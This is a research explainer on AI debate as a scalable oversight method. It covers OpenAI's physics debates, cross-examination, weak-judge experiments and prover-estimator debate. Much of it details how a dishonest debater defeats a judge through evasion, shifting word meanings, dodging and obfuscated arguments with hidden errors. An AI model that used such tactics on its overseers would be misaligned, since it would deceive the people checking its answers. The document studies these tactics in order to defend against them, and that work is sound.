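Human experts stood in for the AI systems. Paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and wrong answers, and so does training a model on laypeople's ratings. The team hoped rules that rewarded human experts for honesty would also work for models.

In each debate, one person honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. One was a harder version of the ice-cube question, in which the floating cube contains a large air bubble. The team gave up on a puzzle about slinkies because none of the debaters could explain what videos showed happening.

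At first the debaters took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing and judges who had read only one explanation, of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, and the team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one.

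Barnes and colleagues concluded that the rules were at fault. They set a new target for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. They also stopped planning statistical comparisons and mostly debated among themselves, changing the rules whenever the dishonest side found a way to win. This let them work quickly, but as a result their evidence consists of particular debates that went wrong and examples of how a new rule would help, with no measured error rates.

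### How the dishonest side escaped

The dishonest debater often avoided giving a clear answer. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead. Judges had trouble keeping track of which questions were still open, and in many debates both people ended up repeating their most compelling points.

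A dishonest debater could also frame the debate by breaking the problem down in the wrong way. Each later claim might be true, but together they led to the wrong answer. The honest debater then spent the debate attacking its opponent's account, which seemed to work less well than presenting its own.

To stop one side from setting the terms, the team made the format symmetrical. Both debaters wrote at the same time, both had to make a positive case, and both got to attack the other's. To stop evasion, it made the debate zoom in on one disagreement at a time:

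1. Each debater supports its position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters altogether.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one.
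5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a fixed depth, the judge decides who won the last round, and that decides the whole debate.

A debater can no longer change the subject, because the next round concerns only the disputed point. But these rules made ambiguity easier to exploit, since a claim taken from a longer argument and shortened to a few words can mean several things.

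### One phrase with two meanings

Bob's last line in the ice-cube debate, that a cube does not get any smaller by turning into water, seemed to contradict his earlier remark that water expands when it freezes. If the debate continues and Alice points this out, Bob can reply that he was talking about weight, since no water leaves the glass, and the contradiction disappears. If Alice then objects that an equal weight of water need not take up as much room as the ice did, Bob can return to the lump of ice above the rim and say that it has to go somewhere.

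Bob's argument needs "smaller" to mean two different things:

| Meaning of "smaller" | "The cube gets no smaller when it melts" | "So the ice above the rim will need extra room" |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter | True | Does not follow, because water takes up less room than the same weight of ice |
| Less bulky | False, because about 33 millilitres of ice become 30 of water | Follows |

Neither meaning makes both steps sound, but Bob only has to defend whichever step Alice is attacking. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

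The judge can't just punish ambiguity, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too. For example, Barnes and colleagues found several reasonable readings of "the displacement due to the iceberg" for an iceberg containing an air bubble. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but water spills only if the total displacement of ice and air increases, which it doesn't. The honest debater could try to explain this switch in meaning, but that didn't work reliably.

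If a term had only two possible meanings, Alice could ask Bob which one he meant. Barnes and colleagues accept this, but they were more worried about concepts whose definitions would be longer than the judge can read. Some ambiguity would then remain after every clarification, and the dishonest debater could always pick whichever meaning was convenient.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Cross-examination prevents this by putting the question to a version of Bob who doesn't know how the debate went on:

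1. Bob makes a statement, and the system keeps a copy of Bob as he was at that moment.
2. Alice later picks out the statement and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters, without having seen any later move.
4. Alice can put the question to about ten fresh copies, none of which knows what the others answered.
5. Alice uses the answers to decide which part of Bob's argument to attack, and can quote one to the judge.

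The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on the exchanges that a debater quotes. Questioning a language model this way doesn't require saving anything elaborate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the technique as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. The debater then brings the answer into the main debate.

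In the ice-cube debate, Alice would ask a copy of Bob, taken just after his last line, "By 'smaller', do you mean lighter or less bulky?" The copy doesn't know which step she will attack.

If the copy answers "lighter", Alice attacks the inference by quoting Bob's own remark that water expands when it freezes. That means the same weight takes up less room after melting. If the copy answers "less bulky", she uses the same remark to attack the statement itself. If different copies give different answers, she can quote whichever answer conflicts with what Bob is saying now.

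The copy might also refuse to choose. Alice can then rephrase the question to address its objection, and if it still won't commit to an answer, she can show the judge the exchange. Barnes and colleagues argue that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true should not be able to rely on that claim later. They were less sure of this than of the rest, and thought a strategy mixing evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination.

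The judge now only has to compare two short quotations, or check one step of the argument with the meaning of "smaller" fixed, instead of working out what the word meant across the whole debate.

Asking many copies of a debater the same question makes it easy to expose one who wavers. If each copy has a 50% chance of saying "lighter", the chance that at least one of ten will say it is 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9%. But the rules let the questioner choose which answer to show, which also helps a dishonest questioner. If an honest debater's copies misspeak 5% of the time, the chance of at least one slip in ten answers is about 40%. A judge who sees a single damaging answer should therefore know how many times the opponent asked.

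### Two suspects in separate rooms

Barnes and colleagues state that cross-examination extends the class of problems that perfect debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which most theorists believe is larger. When the answer to a problem in NEXP is yes, there is a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time.

The gain has the same source as Alice's advantage over Bob. In the prime-counting example, each claim was a number that the judge could read in full. Suppose instead that the debate is about a very long computation, and the computer's memory at each stage is a table too big for the transcript. Bob claims a false result and summarises the table at the start, midpoint and end. His summary of the midpoint fits a vast number of tables, including some that follow from the start and others that lead to the end, but none that do both. Whichever half Alice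 challenges, Bob can say he meant a table that makes that half correct.

With cross-examination, Alice asks copies of Bob as he was at the start of the debate for single entries in the tables. The copies can't adapt their answers to her challenge, so if they answer consistently, they have in effect committed Bob to one complete table for each stage. Alice traces the error to one step of the computation, where the judge has to read only a few entries. If Bob changes one of those entries, she quotes his copies' answers.

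Complexity theorists had already studied a similar situation. In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser describe two people suspected of robbing a bank together. If they are innocent, they can make a better case when the police question them separately, because matching stories are then stronger evidence. The suspects may agree on a strategy beforehand, as *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (2018) explains, but they cannot talk once the questioning starts.

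A single suspect can tailor each answer to the questions already asked. Fortnow and colleagues proved that questioning separated suspects is as powerful as questioning a source that had to fix all its answers in advance. In their proof, the questioner asks several randomly chosen suspects each question and rejects the story if they disagree. They also showed that this method works only for problems in NEXP, and Babai, Fortnow and Lund later showed that it works for all of them.

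Unlike the suspects, who are on the same side, Alice and Bob are opponents. This matters because the classical proofs need problems with exact mathematical definitions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems about such questioning fail when the answer depends on human judgement, which the questioner can consult but has no formula for. Making the two sides compete avoids this problem.

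The results for PSPACE and NEXP also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed rules under which the honest debater needs little more time than it would take to solve the problem without a debate, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. With cross-examination, one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other names a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In a debate about a long legal contract, human raters might have to read only a few sentences.

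Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that cross-examination saves the judge work even on problems that ordinary debate can solve. The judge's time would otherwise grow with the memory the computation uses, but with cross-examination it depends on the length of a single question to a human and grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. These results assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that people could check the entire argument given enough time. They do not help when an argument contains an error that neither debater can find, a problem the OpenAI team also ran into.

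### Copies that cannot coordinate

The OpenAI debaters could not copy themselves, so the team devised two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the statement in question. The opponent confirms what it meant, and they replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

The other substitute, which the team had not tested, puts a pair of debaters on each side. Bob's partner leaves the room and later sees only the debate up to the disputed statement, plus any notes Bob left. Bob and his partner both answer the question. Alice's partner, who has seen the whole debate, then tries to guess which answer came from Bob's partner, and Alice's side wins if the guess is right. One reader of the writeup objected that a blind guess is right half the time, so any side that expects to lose should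 demand the test.

AI systems are easier to copy, but training them this way could be unstable. Each copy does best when its answers match those of its fellow copies but the opponent, which is also a copy of the same model, can't predict them. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, in which teammates must make the same move but can't secretly agree on it. They suspected that such a game has no stable solution for training to settle on.

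How to combine cross-examination with newer debate rules is also unresolved. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists this as an open problem for a form of debate that drops counterarguments to cope with errors that are too hard to find.

### Does the conflict matter?

Alice can put two quotations side by side, but the judge still has to see that they conflict. Model judges have improved at this when the statements are exact. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models deliberately contradictory descriptions of where imaginary places lay relative to one another. GPT-4o pointed out the contradiction in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58%, and o4-mini in 99%.

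Contradictions are harder to detect in ordinary prose. *LegalWiz* (2025) used legal documents to test a model that classifies whether one passage contradicts another. The model found 81.6% of the places where a document contradicted itself, but only 37.3% of the passages it flagged were real contradictions. A debater could exploit such false alarms by quoting two compatible statements that look inconsistent. Cross-examination helps the honest side only if the judge can follow that side's explanation of why the statements are compatible.

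Even a real contradiction doesn't show that a debater's answer is wrong. DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) argue that the main goal of cross-examination in court is to undermine a witness's testimony through higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how far to trust the witness. The event may still have happened just as the witness described.

The OpenAI rules tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and to rule against any debater who has clearly lied or misled. A clear lie by one debater therefore decides the debate, and the judge doesn't have to weigh two large arguments against each other. The assumption will often be false, but Barnes and colleagues argue that it only needs to make honesty the best strategy. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, it doesn't matter how the judge treats two liars. They do worry that early in training,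 when neither debater is fully honest, the judge may not reliably reward the one that lies less.

The rule can also punish an honest mistake. If Alice corrects her careless remark that ice and water are equally dense, Bob can quote both statements, one of which must be false, even though her main argument never depended on the remark. A judge who takes the slip as proof of dishonesty will reject the right answer. But if the judge lets Alice explain that the slip doesn't affect her argument, Bob must get the same chance, and another reader of the writeup predicted that a debater who can't defend a point will start arguing that it is irrelevant.

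## Catching a debater who does not answer the point

A debater may be right to call a point irrelevant, or may have good reason to ignore it. In competitive debating, though, leaving a point unanswered counts against a team. The *General Debate Judge Guide*, written for a student tournament, requires judges to treat an unanswered, or "dropped", argument as true even if they disagree with it. The team that dropped it loses that argument but can still win the round. NCFCA's *Team Policy Debate Judge Reminders and FAQs* (2024), from an American debating league, is more lenient, since speakers with limited time may reasonably ignore a lesser argument if a more important one outweighs it. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructed its AI judges to note each dropped argument and consider how much it weakened the side that dropped it.

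Irving and colleagues instead proposed an AI debate in which a debater only has to expose a flaw in one of its opponent's arguments and can ignore the rest.

Without this rule, debaters would have to answer every point on every branch of a large argument, so the debate could not stay on a single branch. The rule also discourages padding, because if one bad reason is enough to lose, Bob should give only reasons he can defend. A debater who had to answer everything could lose to an opponent who made more claims, since a false claim often takes longer to refute than to make.

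Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one, so they thought judges might need explicit instructions. The rule also works poorly for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence. They suggested that debaters making such arguments state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a piece only if the stated confidence is too high.

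### When silence is evasion

The one-flaw rule makes responsiveness harder to judge. A judge in competitive debate can list the arguments and cross off the ones that got an answer. In an AI debate, a debater who leaves an argument unanswered might be evading it or might have chosen a better target.

Both happen in the ice-cube debate. In move 5, Alice ignores Bob's remark that water expands when it freezes. This doesn't weaken her case, which holds even though the remark is true. In move 4, Bob ignores Alice's question about how much water the cube pushes aside. That omission counts against him, because the correct answer is that the cube pushes aside its own weight of water, which leads to Alice's conclusion.

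The judge can therefore assume the ignored point is true and ask whether the speaker's case still stands. To do this, the judge has to follow the argument, whereas a formal relevance rule only checks which move a reply is aimed at. Under this test, the attacker may choose which argument to challenge, but the defender has to answer the challenge, because one flaw is enough to lose.

Sometimes a debater's honest answer is that nobody knows. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise a debater could avoid any question by calling it unanswerable.

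### Listeners who miss a dodge

People often fail to notice when a speaker answers a different question. *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) reports four experiments in which people heard a mock political debate. One speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care, and the researchers changed only the question before it. Listeners then picked which of four questions they had heard, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

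In the first experiment, 333 people watched a four-minute video. Some heard a question about health care and others heard one about illegal drug use, but the speaker gave the same answer to both. Among those with no special instructions, 88% remembered the health-care question, but only 39% remembered the drugs question. Many who forgot it thought the speaker had been asked about health care. A separate group read the answer at leisure, and 94% matched it to the health-care question, so the answer wasn't ambiguous.

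Whether listeners remembered the drugs question depended heavily on what they were paying attention to. Of those told to think about whether they liked the speakers, 25% remembered it, no better than guessing. Of those told to check whether the speakers answered their questions, 69% remembered it, so nearly a third got it wrong even though they were looking for this fault.

The second experiment, with 243 people, added a question about the War on Terror, which has much less to do with health care. This time 54% remembered the drugs question and 70% remembered the terrorism question. Listeners also rated the speaker on trust, likeability, honesty and capability, on a scale from 1 to 6. He averaged 3.46 when he answered the right question and 3.28 when he dodged the drugs question, a difference that could be due to chance. He averaged only 2.75 when he dodged the terrorism question.

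In the third experiment, with 275 people, the speaker sometimes answered the right question in the same words but with added pauses and "um"s. Listeners rated this answer 2.78, compared with 3.24 for a fluent answer to the wrong question.

The simplest and most effective remedy was to keep the text of the question on the screen during the answer. When Rogers and Norton did this in their fourth experiment, with 288 people, the share who remembered the drugs question rose from 39% to 88%.

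These figures measure memory for the question, only an indirect sign of noticing a dodge. They also vary between experiments. The same clip of the drugs question, without the text on screen, gave 39% in two experiments and 67% in another. But displaying the question had a large effect, which suggests that a debate judge should see each question next to its reply. The exact wording matters too. Rogers and Norton warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" could make dodging easier. Bob's remark about the seas would look like a fair reply to the caption "melting ice", but not to Alice's question about weight.

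### Testing whether the exchange helps

A language model that judges a debate has the whole transcript but might not use it. Elasky and colleagues tested how much each part of a debate helps a weaker judge decide whether an answer is correct. They used 976 competitive-programming problems, where a correct program has to pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid. A later write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added more than 700 hard mathematics problems.

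The judge could see the full problem, so the debaters had no secret text to quote. Each judge was a weaker model from the same family as the debaters, and sometimes much weaker. On the grid puzzles, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% by itself and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

The judge assessed the same kind of answer under four conditions:

- **Answer only:** the judge sees the proposer's answer.
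- **Consultancy:** the proposer also makes two speeches defending it.
- **Answer and critique:** a critic says whether it agrees with the answer and why, and nobody replies.
- **Full debate:** two rounds of speeches follow the critique. The proposer and critic speak simultaneously in each round, so neither can respond to the other until the next one.

The scores below are *macro-F1*, the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. F1 is high when the judge finds most of the answers in a category and rarely puts others there by mistake. A perfect judge gets a macro-F1 of 1, and a judge can't score well by approving everything. If 60.8% of the answers are correct, a judge that approves them all is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

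| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
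| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three rows, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. With the Gemini models, for example, wrong approvals fell from 18.3% of all verdicts to 8.3%. In the other two programming rows, debate made no detectable difference.

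Elasky and colleagues also count the larger Qwen pair and gpt-oss as successes in mathematics. But gpt-oss did just as well when the judge saw only the answer. Debate beat consultancy for gpt-oss because the proposer's speeches made the judge worse, and debate only returned the judge to its answer-only performance.

The size of the gain also depends on the judge. For the larger Qwen pair on programming, a simpler judge prompt cut debate's lead over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3. Keeping the original prompt but using the 122B model as the judge cut the lead from 14.0 points to 3.3.

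In the comments on the later write-up, a researcher who had worked on adversarial debate objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like "a scaffolded grader" than a debater. He also worried that macro-F1 favours debate, because consultancy makes judges approve more often and macro-F1 penalises lopsided verdicts. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point. On the second, they calculated that lopsided verdicts could explain only about one point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair on programming. Plain accuracy also rose in all five cases they count as successes, by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

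### What a useful critique requires

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just accepting and summarising them.

The first condition concerns the gap between the critic and the judge in how well they classify answers. Every debater in the code and logic experiments was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone can't explain why debate helped some pairs and not others. With gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the judge at classifying answers, and with the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better, so these judges had almost nothing to gain from the critic's arguments.

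To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read a set of transcripts and record whether the judge had checked the answer itself, such as by running through the program by hand. When the three judges that benefited reached correct verdicts in full debates, they had checked 91% to 100% of the time. The gpt-oss judge checked less when a critic was present. It checked 82% of the time in consultancies, but only 31% in full debates and 16% when it saw just the answer and critique.

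In one gpt-oss debate, for example, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right output was 1. In its last speech, the critic identified zero as the input that broke the program but misstated the program's output. The judge effectively dodged this point. It replied that the program had a special case for zero, which it didn't, and then rebutted a formula from one of the critic's earlier speeches. It approved the wrong answer with 99% confidence.

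A debate between the larger Qwen models went better. The program was supposed to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. The judge had approved it after trying the examples in the problem. The critic then pointed out that the program accepted totals that were too small. With three nodes the minimum is 5, but the program also accepted 3 and 4. The judge made up a new test, found the error and rejected the program.

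The two conditions are plausible, but the evidence can't separate them, because both failed in the same two of the only five pairs that Elasky and colleagues examined this way. No person checked Claude Opus's labels, and the rates above cover only correct verdicts. The judges look worse in the later write-up. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is because the critic makes mistakes on harder problems. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often "just rubber stamping" the critic's view, despite instructions to check for itself.

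Requiring the judge to check more can also backfire. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked. The judge, which had been told to verify independently, reported a nonexistent bug that the line of code just above it already prevented.

### Removing the rebuttals

The rebuttals after the critique made little difference. In seven of the table's eight rows, full debate scored within two points of the version without rebuttals. In the other row, the smaller Qwen pair scored five points lower on mathematics with rebuttals than without. For the pairs in the first three rows, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of the problems.

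For those pairs, then, at most about 6% of verdicts depended on anything the debaters said after the critique. A judge that ignores this later exchange can't reward a debater for answering well in it. If the ice-cube judge chose its verdict after move 2, Bob would earn the same reward whether he answered Alice's question in move 4 or talked about the seas.

The transcripts contain evasions that deserved a penalty. On one grid puzzle, the critic complained that the proposer's answer had a 7 where it had a 6. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated the complaint without rereading the row. In a programming debate, another critic skipped a step while working through a correct program. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the same faulty working.

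An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the judge ignored the rebuttals, because two competent rebuttals may have cancelled out. A better test would be to replace one good answer with an evasive one, keep the rest of the debate the same, and see whether the verdict changes. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, so their experiment can't show whether an evasive answer would change the verdict. Simultaneous speeches also give debaters less chance to respond, since neither side can answer what the other says in the final round.

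Elasky and colleagues caution that their result applies to judging finished answers, and that rebuttals might still help in training, for example by giving models more varied arguments to learn from. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra rebuttal helped in training when the judge was weak, but not with their standard judge. Graded rewards could also reflect effects that don't change the verdict. If a good rebuttal raises a debater's votes from five out of eight to seven, the winner stays the same but the debater's reward increases.

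Debaters also need a reason to engage with each other. Elasky and colleagues had earlier tried a format in which two debaters each proposed a solution, and the judge assessed each debater only on the quality of its final answer. They abandoned it because neither debater had anything to gain by responding to the other.

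## Arguments that look sound at every step and still mislead

A debater may know that an opponent's conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake. The OpenAI team that ran the physics debates encountered this problem even after writing rules against evasion and adding cross-examination to stop debaters from shifting what they meant. Dishonest debaters could still produce an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. As far as the team could tell, such arguments existed for every physics question it was studying.

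### One wrong step in a hundred

For example, suppose N is the product of two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long, and the debate is about whether N is prime. Alice correctly says it isn't, because she has run a quick test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors.

Bob says N is prime. If it weren't, he points out, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root. He divides that span into 100 ranges and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. The smaller of N's two secret prime factors lies in one of the ranges, so 99 of Bob's claims are true and one is false. Neither debater can tell which claim is false, because N is too large for them to factor.

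Alice has to pick one range to dispute. If each range is equally likely to hold the factor, she has a 99% chance of picking a true claim, which Bob can then defend honestly. If she picks the false one, Bob divides that range into 100 smaller ones and she has to guess again. Her chance of following the error through both rounds is 1 in 10,000.

Bob's argument is coherent, since none of his 100 claims contradicts another and together they imply that N is prime. He is also responsive, because he meets every challenge with a further argument for the disputed claim. Questioning copies of Bob wouldn't help, because they don't know where the factor is either.

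Checking steps at random doesn't help much. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that a 100-step argument is equally likely to be flawless or to contain exactly one wrong step:

| Steps checked | Chance of hitting the wrong step, if there is one | Probability that the argument is flawless, if every checked step is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
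| 90 | 90% | 90.9% |

A judge who checks ten steps of a long argument and finds them all sound has learned almost nothing about whether the conclusion is true. To become confident, the judge has to read nearly the whole argument, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

Bob can build such an argument without large numbers. To defend a false claim F, he picks a statement A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true. He then asserts that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is, so exactly one is false, but nobody knows which. Bob can split each assertion again in the same way, and after seven rounds of splitting he has 128 statements, of which one is false.

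### Honest arguments look much the same

To the judge, Alice's case appears to have a similar weakness. She relies on a proof that her quick test never misclassifies a prime. Bob can reply that this proof must contain a mistake, though he can't say where. The judge now has two complicated arguments, and each debater says the other's has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in Alice's argument is correct, and almost every step in Bob's is too.

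The OpenAI team didn't expect this example to defeat a real debate. Alice could argue that a mistake in her proof would be far easier to find than a factor of N, so the failure to find one counts in her favour. But the misleading physics arguments couldn't be identified in a similar way, because some honest ones were also long and depended on many steps. An expert might sense that Bob's approach makes a problem needlessly messy, but that sense comes from having solved many problems and is hard to justify to a layperson within a debate.

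The evidence consists of worked examples, so it doesn't show how often an equally skilled opponent would fail to find the error. A reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts, and the reply was that it had not done so systematically.

Even so, the examples weaken the analogy with complexity theory, where debaters have unlimited computing power and could factor N. The team concluded that when debaters are limited, a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few flaws. If the conclusion of a 100-step argument failed only when at least 30 steps were wrong, ten random checks of a failed argument would miss every wrong step only about 2% of the time.

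### Making the debater write everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires a debater to write out every step before the opponent names a bad one, so an error can't hide in an unexpanded step. For the number N, Bob would have to rule out every candidate factor, and he would never finish. If he does finish an argument, Alice can go through it in about the time he took to write it.

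This gives up much of what made debate attractive, because the whole argument now has to be short enough to write down.

The rules also allow for disagreement among people. Suppose a debater is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study as badly flawed. It has to estimate what share of people would agree with that decision, say 75%. If its opponent disputes the estimate, the system polls a sample of people, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

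This works only for conclusions that small errors in the estimates can't overturn. The average of many yes-or-no answers barely moves if one answer changes. But any single change flips whether the number of yeses is odd or even, so that question would be hopeless to debate.

For conclusions that are robust in this sense, the number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. The formula in the published rules gives roughly 20 million judgements of one disputed step if an error in the estimates can change the final probability by no more than its own size. A practical system might need far fewer, because the formula is only meant to prove that some fixed number is enough, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

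### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict.

The judge needs to read very few bits. Suppose one debater again writes out every step, this time of a computation in which each step combines two earlier bits into a new one. If there are a million steps, the opponent can identify a wrong step with 20 bits, because 2^20 is just over a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, the disputed result and the two bits it came from, 23 bits in total. For a trillion steps, the judge would read 43.

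Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They give a figure of around 20 bits for a question a million bits long. That is close to the minimum when the answer depends on every bit of the question, because a judge who reads k bits can take account of at most 2^k positions. The theorem gives the upper limit only up to a constant multiple, so some problems may need several times as many.

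The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and an exact computation that everyone agrees on. It counts only what the judge reads, and the debaters may have to write vastly more. It also relies on the opponent to point to the error, which nobody can do in an obfuscated argument. If someone could tell the judge the factor and which of Bob's ranges it was in, a single division would settle the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge can still read so little when debaters have limited computing power, or when the verdict depends on human values.

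### Betting on where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer protocol meant to keep the efficiency of exploring only part of an argument. One debater, the *prover*, gives an answer and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, no longer has to find the flaw and only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.

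1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. Together they imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. The prover gains if the new figure differs from the old one in the direction it predicted, and loses if the difference goes the other way.
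5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new figure.

Suppose Bob is the prover in the debate about N and Alice is the estimator. She knows that one of the 100 ranges contains a factor but not which one, so she gives each of Bob's claims a 99% chance of being true. Bob now has to say where she is wrong. If he picks a range and bets that 99% is too low, he gains 0.01 if the range has no factor and loses 0.99 if it has one. On average he gains

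0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Bob therefore gains nothing from an error that neither debater can find. Alice only has to be honest about her uncertainty; she doesn't have to find the flaw.

A dishonest estimator can abuse the same freedom. Suppose Alice, the prover, has a correct argument with 100 essential steps. Bob, the estimator, says that each step is 99% likely to be right but that exactly one is wrong, so her conclusion is false. Alice can bet that any one of the probabilities is too low, but she gains only 0.01 because Bob has spread one large error across all 100 steps.

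The protocol therefore needs an assumption called *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Alice's argument has ρ = 100, since a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certainly false.

A majority vote among studies is much more stable. If 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, ten of the 40, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion, as in empirical science or law. For mathematical proofs, which usually lack this stability, they suggest having a computer check the proof instead.

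The main theorem has two parts, where d is the number of times the debate breaks a claim down:

- **An honest prover can win.** If the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, its expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **A dishonest prover gains less.** For any prover, some estimator can hold its average reward to its share of correct answers divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin η. The estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover.

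The second part doesn't require stability. The rules reject unstable arguments, even correct ones, so a failure of the assumption makes debate less useful but doesn't help a liar. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a faulty definition of stability and a mistake in the main theorem.

The rewards can be tiny. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a prover that is always right earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039, while one that is right 60% of the time earns at most about 0.0023 plus η. Training has to detect this difference of less than 0.002 when a single bet in the last round can win or lose up to 1. The estimator can shrink η, but the compute it needs grows with 1/η² and with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims the second factor is about a billion, so the prover has to break claims into very few parts at a time.

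The proof also gives little guidance on how to train a good estimator. It builds one by repeatedly correcting whatever errors the prover could exploit, and each correction requires the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure, which shows only that a suitable estimator of modest size exists. The guarantee holds only on average, so the judge can still be wrong on particular questions.

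Theorists are still looking for ways around these limits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* observes that prover-estimator debate needs arguments with sufficiently stable parts, and presents another protocol. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover and no opponent.

### Training models under the new rules

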